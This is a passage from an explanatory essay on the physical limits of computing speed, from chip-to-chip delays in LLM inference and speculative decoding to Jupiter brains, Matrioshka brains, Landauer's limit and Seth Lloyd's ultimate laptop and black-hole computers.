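Answers come fastest with 26 chips, and a thousand would be slower than eight. The last row overstates the delay, because engineers would replace such a large ring with a branching network whose delay grows more slowly. But real systems do get worse once a model spreads beyond one server. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVIDIA's standard software for these exchanges was fast within a server but scaled poorly across several.

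With the number of chips that minimises the time per token, that time is roughly proportional to D^(2/3) × R^(1/3), where D is the total delay if each exchange between chips took one hop, and R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. Halving the delay of each exchange cuts the time per token by about 37 per cent, while doubling the memory bandwidth cuts it by about 21 per cent.

Larger models are slower even on the number of chips that makes them fastest. The number of layers has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters, and with that growth, the time per token increases as the square root of the number of parameters. Erdil checked this against Google's PaLM models. Those with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, so a model 68 times as large took eight times as long. At that rate, a model with a hundred times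 as many parameters would take ten times as long per token, and it would solve a problem sooner than the smaller model only if it used less than a tenth as many tokens.

### Speed and cost

Reading the weights takes the same time whether the chips use them for one request or for fifty, so companies process many requests in a batch. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slower. Erdil calculated the trade-off for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, assuming that H100s rent for $2 an hour. Eight chips serving 58 requests at once would give each user 61 tokens per second, at $1.31 per million tokens. The highest possible speed, 122 tokens per second, would take 48 chips working on a single request. At the same rent, that comes to about $220 per million tokens, more than 160 times the price for twice the speed.

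If exchanges took no time, faster answers would be far cheaper. A company could spread each matrix over eight times as many chips to get four times the speed for twice the cost per token, and could keep doing this indefinitely.

Batching helps less with long documents, because the stored results for the earlier text are different for each user. Mistral Large 2 has 244 gigabytes of weights, and with 100,000 tokens per user, the chips must also read 36 gigabytes of stored results for each user. With more than about seven users, they spend more time reading stored results than reading the weights.

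### Faster exchanges

Engineers have shortened the exchanges considerably since Erdil built his model. Chips usually pause to confirm that they are all ready before they share data, and again afterwards. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) removes these pauses by using the data itself as the signal that it has arrived. One way is to fill the receiving memory in advance with a value that never occurs in the calculation, so that any other value must be new data. The time for small messages among four NVIDIA GB200 chips fell from 11 microseconds to 2.4. Among 64 chips, the fastest versions also took about 2.4 microseconds for the smallest messages.

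The same team calculated a hardware minimum of 1.4 microseconds. Writing data into another chip's memory takes 0.8 microseconds of this, and fetching data from each chip's own fast memory takes the rest.

In *flash-comm*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2026) used a similar method on eight newer B300 chips and measured 3.3 microseconds for a small exchange. At that speed, the exchanges in the 120-layer example would take 0.8 milliseconds per token instead of 2.2, which would raise the ceiling from 460 tokens per second to about 1,250.

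The gain in real use is smaller because exchanges take only part of the total time, 11 per cent in a workload that Wang and colleagues examined. *SiFAR* (2026) reports a larger share for a small model with 8 billion parameters on eight chips, where removing the exchanges altogether raised throughput by 43 per cent. Shen and colleagues cut the time between tokens by 7 to 13 per cent on four chips.

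Shorter exchanges also make it worthwhile to use more chips. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled chips similar to NVIDIA's recent ones, with exchanges taking 0.2 microseconds in small groups and 1.5 microseconds in large ones. Llama 3.1 405B reached 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. Llama 3 70B went from 486 on 8 chips to about 2,100 on 128. Using sixteen times as many chips made the larger model nine times as fast but the smaller one only about four times as fast, because the chips had less data to divide up and read.

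### Speeds in 2026

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual chips for AI, including the H100 and B300, keep a model's weights in separate memory chips. Some companies have built machines that keep the weights in much faster memory on the processor chip itself. Cerebras makes its processor from a whole wafer, a disc of silicon that other manufacturers would cut into many chips. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX instead connects 256 chips in a rack.

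The table gives the output speed for a single request. The figures come from vLLM (a project that develops software for running models), Wang and colleagues, KDnuggets' *Top 5 Super Fast LLM API Providers* and NVIDIA.

| Hardware or service | Model | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, one request at a time | Qwen 3.5 397B | 163 | vLLM |
| Eight B300 GPUs, 16 requests at once | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 340 | Wang and colleagues |
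| Baseten's public service | gpt-oss-120B | 242 | KDnuggets |
| Cerebras wafers | gpt-oss-120B | up to 3,115 | KDnuggets |
| Groq 3 LPX, one request at a time | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | NVIDIA |

The two gpt-oss-120B rows are the fairest comparison because both use the same model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the Groq figure on a machine that had no other users. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the fastest public service for the same model reached 870 tokens per second, but it was also serving other customers.

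The Groq rack can read its memory at 40 petabytes a second, so at one byte per weight it could read all of Gemma's 31 billion weights in 0.8 microseconds. Generating a token took 291 microseconds. Because reading takes so little of that time, exchanges between chips matter much more. NVIDIA plans every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so a chip can send data without first checking that the receiver is ready or that the link is free. The delay from one chip to another is 0.35 microseconds.

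The drawback is that each Groq chip holds only about half a gigabyte of data, compared with 288 gigabytes for one of NVIDIA's latest GPUs, so very large models need thousands of chips in several racks. Companies still run some of their leading models on similarly fast hardware. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI uses Cerebras wafers for the "Ultrafast" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most users get much lower speeds, and NVIDIA says today's most popular AI agent tools run at around 60 tokens per second. At that rate, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take five and a half minutes, compared with six seconds at the speed of the Groq test.

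### Shortening the chain

Developers can also speed up answers with *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model generates several draft tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a question. Software keeps a draft token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small one did. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft tokens and draws a replacement that corrects for the difference between the models. Any given text is therefore exactly as likely as if the large model had generated it alone.

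If each guess has a probability a of being right, Erdil gives the average number of tokens from k guesses as

(1 − aᵏ) / (1 − a)

With five guesses and an 80 per cent chance for each, every pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token, a round takes 1.5 times as long as one ordinary pass, so the text appears 2.2 times as fast. More guesses add little. Even an unlimited number of guesses that took no time would yield only five tokens per pass, because sooner or later one of them is wrong. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, says the technique can double output speed in practice without raising costs.

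*Diffusion language models* shorten the chain further by not writing tokens strictly in order. They start with a block of blank or random tokens and revise all of them in every pass. If 64 tokens need 16 passes, the chain is a quarter as long as an ordinary model's. But words chosen at the same time may not fit together, and the advantage disappears if good text needs nearly as many passes as it has tokens.

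A smaller change shortens the work within each layer. Google's PaLM models ran the attention and feedforward blocks in parallel instead of one after the other, which can halve the number of exchanges. Davies and colleagues concluded that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would take algorithmic changes like this, smaller models or shorter texts. NVIDIA has since demonstrated 10,996 tokens per second on the Groq rack, using the 31-billion-parameter Gemma.

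Models with separate experts, called mixture-of-experts models, read fewer weights for each token, but their chain of steps is as long as before. The round trip to the experts can take longer than an ordinary exchange. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) measured 17.4 microseconds for the round trip on eight B300s with one token per chip, about five times as long as the small exchange that Wang and colleagues measured. The saving in reading also shrinks as batches grow. If each token uses one expert in 32 and the choices are random, a batch of 100 tokens will need about 96 per cent of the experts.

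Running many attempts at the same problem in parallel raises throughput but does not deliver an answer sooner. A user can take the most common answer or have a program check them all, but must first wait for the attempts to finish, and each attempt is a full chain. The attempts may also slow one another down. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that on smaller machines, having to read the stored text of many long attempts makes every attempt take longer. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, going from 16 simultaneous requests to 512 raised total output from about 5,400 tokens per second to 52,000, but each request ran at less than a third of its former speed. The same trade-off applies to teams of separate agents.

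### How far away the speed of light is

Light takes 10 nanoseconds to cross a two-metre-wide machine through glass fibre. A model with 120 layers and two exchanges per layer needs at least 240 crossings per token, which take 2.4 microseconds. This delay alone would limit the model to about 400,000 tokens per second, roughly 1,200 times the speed of the B300 test and 120 times that of the Groq test. These ratios are rough because the models have different numbers of layers. No real machine could reach this limit, since its circuits also need time to calculate and fetch data. Shen and colleagues call their 1.4-microsecond minimum the hardware's "speed of light", but light in fibre could cross the two-metre machine 140 times in that period.

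Distance matters more in larger machines. If each exchange had to cross a hall 100 metres wide, the speed of light would limit the same model to about 8,000 tokens per second. If each layer's matrices were split between the two data centres in NVIDIA's training test, which are 1,000 kilometres apart, each token would take about two and a half seconds. Putting half of the layers at each site would be faster, but every token would still need a round trip of 21 milliseconds, so the model could produce no more than 48 tokens per second, however fast its chips were.

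## A computer the size of a planet

A *Jupiter brain* is a hypothetical computer as large as a planet. Sandberg credits the name to Perry Metzger. Nobody knows how to build one, but some of its limits are easy to calculate, because they depend on a few well-tested laws of light, heat and gravity.

Sandberg worked through these limits in 1999 and returned to them in a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, which begins with delay. Light takes up to 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R. To keep the delay ratio no higher than 1, the crossing must fit within one cycle of length t, so

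R ≤ ct/2

If a signal must be able to cross the whole computer within one cycle, a computer with a one-nanosecond cycle can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres, or 7.5 if a part must send a request and get the reply within the cycle. A computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, slightly less than the Earth's, would need a cycle of at least 0.04 seconds. It could take at most 25 steps a second, which is slower than some neurons fire.

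The processors inside could still run at a gigahertz. The limit of 25 steps a second applies only to work that needs every part of the machine to stay synchronized.

### Why erasing information makes heat

Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 without checking which. Two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the number of possible states of the world to shrink, so the lost alternative has to reappear somewhere else, as random motion of atoms. In other words, the cell gives off heat. The smallest possible amount, known as Landauer's limit, is

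E = kT ln 2

per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero).

Erasing a bit therefore takes less energy in a colder machine. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggest that advanced civilisations would move towards the cold outer regions of the galaxy for this reason. But a cold surface radiates far less heat. The power it radiates is proportional to T⁴ and the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to T, so the number of bits a machine can erase per second is proportional to T³. A machine at 300 kelvins uses ten times as much energy per bit as one of the same size at 30 kelvins, but it can erase a thousand times as many bits each second.

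A reversible computer avoids the energy loss of erasing information by keeping enough of it to run its calculation backwards. After adding 3 to 5, for example, it can't recover both numbers from the 8 alone, so it also stores the 5. Charles Bennett proved that any calculation can be done this way, with a proportionate increase in running time and somewhat more memory. In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, Robert Bradbury (1999), a futurist who studied star-sized computers, pointed out that a reversible machine needs extra circuits and storage. It also loses time reversing its calculations.

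Reversible circuits also have to run slowly to save much energy. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, states that halving their speed roughly halves the energy they use.

Some erasing is unavoidable. To correct an error, a computer has to turn several possible wrong states into a single right one, which erases information. Sandberg estimates that heat flips a stored bit at a rate proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is now the energy barrier that holds the bit. For a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at room temperature and 10⁻²¹ at half that temperature. Cooling can make errors from heat extremely rare, but it doesn't prevent errors from cosmic rays or software bugs. The computer also has to erase information it takes in from the outside world, because it can't undo that input by running the world backwards.

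### The largest machine that can cool itself

Suppose each cubic metre of a solid sphere gives off P watts, and the sphere cools only by radiating from its surface into space. Each square metre of surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The temperature holds steady when the heat produced inside equals the heat leaving:

(4/3)πR³ × P = 4πR² × σT⁴

Solving for the radius gives the largest sphere that can stay at or below temperature T:

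R = 3σT⁴/P

The result depends heavily on how hot the surface can get. The essay uses 3,600 kelvins, roughly the temperature at which any material made of molecules melts. In 1999 Sandberg used 1,000 kelvins, with 600 as a more cautious choice. The table applies the formula at 3,600, 1,000 and 310 kelvins (body temperature). Quantum-dot logic is a proposed type of circuit that stores bits in the positions of single electrons.

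| Material | Heat per cubic metre | Largest radius at 3,600 K | At 1,000 K | At 310 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 100 million W | 29 cm | 1.7 mm | 0.016 mm |
| Quantum-dot logic | 62,000 W | 460 m | 2.8 m | 2.5 cm |
| Human brain tissue | 14,300 W | 2 km | 12 m | 11 cm |
| Quantum-dot logic at 3% speed | 62 W | 460 km | 2.8 km | 25 m |

Sandberg's best-known figures, 29 centimetres for chip-like hardware and 2 kilometres for brain-like hardware, therefore apply to a machine that is about to melt. At a temperature that real brain tissue could survive, the limit is 11 centimetres, not much bigger than a head.

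A sphere the size of a planet can produce very little heat per unit of volume. With a radius of 6,000 kilometres and a surface temperature of 3,600 kelvins, it could give off about 5 watts per cubic metre, one three-thousandth of the brain's heat output for the same volume. At 1,000 kelvins, the limit falls to 0.03 watts per cubic metre.

### Slower, larger and less unified

The last row of the table shows a way round the heat limit, which is to run reversible circuits more slowly. Each operation then uses less energy, and there are fewer operations per second. At about 3 per cent of the original speed, each effect cuts the heat roughly 32-fold, for a total reduction of about a thousandfold.

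The machine's radius can then be a thousand times larger and its volume a billion times larger. Each cubic metre performs only 1/32 as many operations per second as before, but the whole machine performs about 32 million times as many.

Light travels 32 times as far in each of the longer cycles, so a block of hardware that keeps in step can be 32 times as wide. Despite the slower clock, each block does a thousand times as much work per second. But the machine has grown more than its blocks have, and now contains about 32,000 times as many of them. The delay ratio for the whole machine has risen 32-fold. Any chain of serial steps also takes 32 times as long, so a builder who wanted one quick answer to a hard question would be worse off.

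### Pumping the heat out

Pipes that carry coolant through the interior would allow a denser machine, but they take up room. If each square metre of piping can carry away X watts, the volume V of computing material inside radius R follows the equation

dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X

The first term is the space each extra layer adds, and the second is the part of that layer needed for pipes serving everything beneath it. In a large sphere, the pipes take up nearly all the new space, and the volume of computing material grows only with the surface area.

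The essay takes X to be 100,000 watts. For a sphere of quantum-dot logic one kilometre in radius, the equation then allows computing material to fill half a per cent of the space at full speed and 86 per cent at 3 per cent speed. (The essay gives a tenth of a per cent for the first figure, which seems to be a slip.) Even with pumps, the slower machine does between five and six times as much computing in total.

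The equation leaves out the energy needed to pump coolant through the pipes, which Bradbury thought would be prohibitive. Citing indirect conversations with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, he reported that a one-cubic-centimetre computer using 100,000 watts would already spend tens of per cent of its power on circulating coolant. For a planet-sized machine he put the share above 99.999 per cent, without showing a calculation. A cooler, slower machine would need far less pumping, so his figure counts mainly against Jupiter brains that run hot.

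### Diamond under its own weight

A planet-sized computer also has to hold itself up. The pressure at the centre of a sphere of constant density ρ is

2πGρ²R²/3

where G is the gravitational constant. Sandberg estimated that a diamond crystal gives way when squeezing two atoms together takes as much energy as the bond between them holds. That happens at about 1.6 × 10¹¹ newtons per square metre, which a solid diamond sphere reaches at a radius of 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's.

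This is a rough limit on the crystal. Bodies can be solid at higher pressures, and the pressure at the centre of the Earth is about twice as high, but a computer also needs its atoms to stay where the builder put them.

Halving the structure's density doubles its maximum radius and quadruples its maximum mass, but also doubles the signal delay across it. Sandberg also considered holding up the interior with rotation, electric charge or streams of magnetic pellets, which he called "Rube Goldberg solutions", and found no physical limit to the size of a well-balanced structure. For much heavier objects, the limit is collapse into a black hole.

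### Zeus

In an appendix to the 1999 paper, Sandberg sketched three computers of this kind. The least massive, Zeus, is a nearly solid diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A shield surrounds it, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply its power.

The processing nodes are cubes 0.3 millimetres wide, small enough for light to cross in one picosecond (a thousandth of a nanosecond), the time a node takes to switch. Each node has about 100 links, almost all to near neighbours. On average, only one link per node goes to a distant part of the sphere, but these long links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. Sandberg put the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and filled the interior with links. Zeus would look much like a brain, which for much the same reason has a thin cortex around a mass of white matter.

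Sandberg counted 5 × 10³⁷ nodes in Zeus, but that many nodes of the specified size would fill more than 400,000 spheres as large as Zeus. The outer layer has room for about 5 × 10²⁸. If each completes one cycle per picosecond, Zeus performs 5 × 10⁴⁰ cycles per second, five billionths of the 10⁴⁹ operations given in the appendix. That is still about 5 × 10²² times as many as a one-gigahertz machine with a billion processors performs.

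Heat is a bigger problem for the design. Sandberg kept Zeus at 4 kelvins, one degree above the temperature of empty space. At that temperature its whole surface can radiate only 10 gigawatts, the power Epoch AI allowed for a single AI training run in its 23-site design. At Landauer's limit, 10 gigawatts is enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. Each node could then erase an average of only one bit every 200 million cycles, so the computation would have to be almost perfectly reversible.

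Zeus would probably also have to be slow. At the later essay's figure of 62,000 watts per cubic metre, the outer layer would produce nearly nine trillion times more heat than Zeus can radiate. If heat continues to fall with the square of speed, the circuits would need to run about three million times slower. A warmer Zeus could run faster but would make more errors.

Communication also uses energy, at least about kT joules per bit, although a good design would recover most of it. If the links recovered none, the 10 gigawatts would power only about 70 bits per second on each link.

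### A hierarchy of minds

A signal between distant nodes of Zeus takes about 40 billion node cycles. Sandberg compared this with the human brain, which takes hundreds of milliseconds to act as a whole, although people react to many things faster than that. Fast local systems handle most perception and movement on their own, and slower systems made up of many local ones intervene when needed. He conjectured that adding more levels to this arrangement could support much larger minds despite their signal delays.

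The table shows how the levels might look in a planet-sized machine with nanosecond processors. Each level is as wide as the distance light travels in one of its steps.

| Level | Width | Length of one step | Local units included | Local steps per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local unit | 30 cm | 1 ns | 1 | 1 |
| District | 300 m | 1 µs | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Region | 300 km | 1 ms | 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
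| Planet | 12,000 km | 40 ms | 6 × 10²² | 40 million |

The top level would be fast enough to interact with people. A decision that required ten signal crossings of the planet would take 0.4 seconds, about as long as a person needs for a simple considered response, and it could draw on a vast amount of local computation. According to the essay, the outside world might seem to move at a convenient speed to the system as a whole but seem frozen to its individual members.

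It is harder to settle whether this is one mind or a great many. The human example supports the idea only up to a point. A neuron's pulse lasts about a millisecond, so the brain's slowest level is a few hundred times slower than its fastest, compared with 40 million times in the planet. A neuron also can't make plans, whereas a local unit in the table has about ten times the volume of a human brain and takes 40 million steps for each planetary step. It could plausibly be a mind in its own right, with plenty of time to reach conclusions that the others don't share.

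Sandberg points out that people feel unified despite the delays in their brains, even after losing the corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres. This is weak support for a planet-sized mind, because if people still feel unified without that connection, the feeling is a poor guide to how well the parts of the brain work together.

AI training is a better comparison. Epoch AI's proposed network of 23 sites would produce a single model despite its long delays, because all the sites adopt the same parameters after each step. With DiLoCo, sites exchange results less often, so their copies of the model diverge between exchanges and the result performs somewhat worse. A planetary mind could remain a single mind in a similar way, by regularly making its local units agree, but they would have to reconcile or discard more if they learned more between exchanges.

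### The objection that delay divides a mind

Keith Henson, an engineer who took part in the early mailing-list discussions of Jupiter brains, doubts that very large minds make sense. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, he argues that a mind cannot "be of one mind" if light-speed delays keep much of it from knowing the current situation.

Most of the essay applies the same reasoning to communities. Henson imagines people who have moved their minds into computers and think a million times faster than before. For them, a message to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to take a day and a half. To hear replies within two subjective seconds, they would all have to live within 300 metres of one another. Henson pictures a hollow ball of 28 million such minds, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling and using over 500 gigawatts. Each further tenfold gain in speed would cut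 the population a hundredfold.

Some of the essay's figures are too high. It gives three days for the message across the Earth, and more than 2,000 subjective years for a reply from the opposite side of the Earth's orbit. The correct figure for the reply is 63 years, which is still a long wait.

The argument about communities assumes that people would keep speeding up. Henson thinks they would, because quick thinking impresses others and everyone would have to keep pace. Readers replied that fast minds could work on other projects while they waited, or could be patient by design. One reader, Tim Freeman, accepted that organised communities might stay small but saw no reason why their number would stop growing. Several suggested avoiding the delay with quantum entanglement, but entangled particles can't be used to send a message, because measuring one doesn't change the odds for the other.

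Henson's objection to a single large mind would also rule out the human brain. No part of a brain has current information about the rest, since signals between the hemispheres can be 25 milliseconds old when they arrive. The effect of a delay depends on how much changes while the signal is on its way. Little changes in 40 milliseconds in a mind that deliberates at human speed, so the parts of a planet-sized one could stay nearly up to date with each other. If they changed their conclusions every microsecond, each would be acting on conclusions that the others had since revised thousands of times. The objection therefore works against minds that are both very large and very fast.

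### Computers the size of a solar system

In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), Bradbury called Jupiter brains obsolete because an object that small could not use all of a star's power without melting. He proposed surrounding the star with shells of computing hardware, nested like Russian dolls, and named the result a *Matrioshka brain*. The innermost shell would run hot on starlight, and each shell outside it would run on the waste heat of the one within. He expected this design to use 80 to 90 per cent of the star's energy, compared with about 30 per cent for a single shell, and to give more than 10¹⁵ times the thinking capacity of all humanity.

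The astronomer Jason Wright later showed that for an ideal computer the inner shells add nothing. According to Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, a shell at temperature T₁ around a star at temperature T₀ can compute at a rate proportional to

1/T₁ − 1/T₀

A second shell farther out, at temperature T₂, adds 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel, so the total is exactly what the outer shell could have done alone.

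This result assumes computers at Landauer's limit, which use less energy per operation when they are colder. Today's computers use about a hundred million times as much energy as the limit. For machines whose energy use per operation doesn't depend on temperature, Wright found that nesting does help. Five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvins, would provide about three and a half times the star's output in usable energy, because each shell reuses the heat from the previous one. Bradbury's design could therefore suit computers that use far more energy than Landauer's limit.

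Making the machine larger brings small gains in either case. For an ideal computer that already surrounds its star, the computing rate grows as the square root of the radius, because a wider shell is colder. The mass needed grows as the square of the radius, so doubling the mass adds only about 20 per cent to the computing rate and about 40 per cent to the time signals take to cross the shell. Doubling the computing rate requires 16 times the mass and makes the delay four times as long.

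Sandberg calculated that the shell able to erase the most bits per second would have a radius of 629 light-hours, so a signal could take 52 days to cross it. He considered it far too large to be practical. In a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, messages between two parts would take 11 minutes on average. Bradbury agreed that a larger Matrioshka brain thinks more slowly as a whole. He still preferred it to a Jupiter brain for the largest problems, but conceded that a Jupiter brain might answer some questions sooner.

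## The densest and fastest computers physics allows

A builder could make a computer denser instead of larger. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits of this approach. He imagined an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that runs as fast and stores as much as the laws of physics permit.

### How energy limits speed

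A computer has to move between distinguishable states, as when a bit changes from 0 to 1. In quantum mechanics such a change takes a minimum time, which depends on the available energy. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that if a system's average energy is E, measured from its lowest possible energy, the change takes at least

t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

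A quantum state is a combination of parts that each have a definite energy. Each part behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate equal to its energy divided by h. Suppose a system combines two equal parts, one with no energy and one with energy 2E, so that the average is E. Both hands start pointing the same way. The first stands still while the second makes 2E/h turns per second. After half a turn, which takes h/4E, the hands point in opposite directions and cancel out, and the system is fully distinguishable from its starting state.

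The proof covers every other combination too. After a time t, a part with energy Eₙ has turned through an angle x = 2πEₙt/h. For any angle x that isn't negative,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Averaging this over all the parts replaces x with 2πEt/h. The hands cancel only when the average cosine and the average sine are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/(4E).

One kilogram of matter contains 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, by E = mc². If all of that energy is used for computation, the ultimate laptop can perform at most 4E/h, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors slows each one in proportion, so the total stays the same.

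This figure assumes that bits flip back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system passing through a long series of new states can go only half as fast, or about 3 × 10³³ steps per second per joule. In 1962, Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit of mc²/h, a quarter of Lloyd's figure, but critics objected that he had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle.

A serial processor may be limited to fewer steps per second than its energy would allow. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) argues that no operation can take less than the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, so no serial processor can exceed about 10⁴³ steps per second, whatever its mass. This limit is less certain than the energy limit, because physicists have no established theory of what happens over such short times.

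### How entropy limits memory

A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so it can store S/(k ln 2) bits. The system with the most entropy therefore has the largest possible memory.

To estimate the laptop's memory, Lloyd assumed that its whole mass turned into light inside a one-litre box. The energy E of such radiation is proportional to the volume times the fourth power of the temperature T, so 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules in a litre gives a temperature of about 590 million kelvins. Lloyd compared the working machine to "a little piece of the Big Bang". Its entropy is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Allowing for other kinds of particle changes this very little, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would increase the memory only tenfold.

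Jacob Bekenstein had found a more general limit, which applies to any object of radius R and energy E:

bits ≤ 4π²RE / (hc ln 2)

For the ultimate laptop this allows about 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate. Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound.

### Parallel laptop, serial black hole

If the laptop uses all its memory, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the 10-centimetre machine, and in that time a bit can flip 8.5 billion times. This delay ratio, which Lloyd rounds to 10¹⁰, is about 200 times the ratio for an Earth-sized machine with one-gigahertz processors.

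The laptop therefore has to work in parallel. If every step needs a result from the far side of the laptop, the laptop can complete only about 3 billion steps per second, fewer than the clock cycles of a 4-gigahertz processor. The rest of its 10⁵⁰ operations per second are useful only for computations among nearby bits.

A builder could increase serial speed by concentrating the energy in fewer bits or by compressing the machine. Compression leaves the energy and the total number of operations unchanged, but it reduces the memory and shortens the signal delay. It can continue until the kilogram becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. The table compares the two machines with a less extreme design of Lloyd's, in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit.

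| One-kilogram computer | Memory | Operations per second | Time per flip | Time to cross | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per nucleus | 10²⁵ bits | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ s | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ s | 330,000 |
| Ultimate laptop | 2 × 10³¹ bits | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ s | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ s | 8.5 billion |
| Black hole | 4 × 10¹⁶ bits | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ s | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ s | 0.22 |

The black hole's crossing time is how long a signal takes to travel halfway around its edge. All its bits flip at once, as in the laptop, but each bit can be affected by every other within a single step, so Lloyd calls the black hole serial. It could complete about 10³⁴ steps per second. Its memory would hold about as much as a few hundred large hard drives.

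The delay ratio can't fall much lower. Spreading the same energy over more bits reduces the ratio by making each flip slower, but the Bekenstein bound limits how many bits fit inside a given radius.

Computers that rely on electric forces face a tighter constraint. Lloyd calculated that an operation between two particles, each with the charge of one electron, takes at least 215 times as long as light needs to travel between them. This ratio holds at any distance because moving the particles closer together shortens both times in proportion. Light can therefore pass about 215 particles in a row during one operation, so a block with a delay ratio of 1 would be about 215 particles wide and contain about ten million of them, however tightly they were packed.

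### Reading an answer out of a black hole

According to relativity without quantum mechanics, nothing escapes from a black hole, so a black hole used as a computer could never return a result. In quantum theory, black holes slowly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, which may carry scrambled information about whatever fell in. A user would encode a problem in the matter that forms the hole and decode the answer from the radiation. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform at most 10³² operations. It would release as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb.

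Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, still describe a black hole as "the ultimate serial computer" but doubt that anyone could program one. A hole of mass M performs a number of operations proportional to M⁴ during its lifetime, and its memory is proportional to M². If errors occur at a constant rate, a large enough hole will produce more of them than it has room to record. A one-kilogram hole could tolerate roughly one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. By the paper's formula, a hole that lasted 80 years would have a mass of about 300,000 tonnes and would need an error rate 10¹⁷ times lower.

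The user would also have to wait half the hole's lifetime before learning anything from the radiation, then measure all the radiation collected so far. Some physicists suspect that decoding it would be as hard as breaking a strong cipher.

### Errors, heat and construction

Lloyd's main figures assume that the ultimate laptop makes no errors, but he estimates the effect of errors separately. Correcting an error means expelling information as heat, which can leave only through the surface, at the speed of light or less. The highest error rate the machine can tolerate is therefore about twice the inverse of its delay ratio, which Lloyd puts at about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to pass through the one-litre box, slightly more than the Sun's power output. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would have to run more slowly than the maximum physics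 allows.

He doesn't explain how to build it. Existing quantum computers flip bits as fast as the theorem permits for the energy they use, but they use only the tiny energy of the interactions between their particles and leave the energy in their mass unused. As an example of computing under extreme conditions, he considers two heavy nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator. They have time for about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits before they fly apart, and nobody can program them to do anything useful.

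The design with one bit per nucleus needs no explosion, but getting data in and out would be difficult. Reading 10²³ bits, a hundredth of its memory, would take about 3,000 years at 10¹² bits per second.

### Whether energy is the right limit

Lloyd's speed limit assumes that each operation takes the computer to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this isn't necessary. In Jordan's design, a quantum wave moves along a row of positions, one for each operation. The wave covers a large share of the row at once, so it overlaps heavily with its earlier position as it moves. The machine therefore passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations it performs. The operations happen in a fixed order, but the timing of each one is very uncertain.

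The number of operations per second for each joule can then grow without limit as the computation gets longer. If the forces between the parts have a fixed strength, though, the design uses less energy but doesn't keep getting faster. Jordan also left open whether it could work despite noise. But *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, accepts the main point that energy alone doesn't determine how fast a computer can run.

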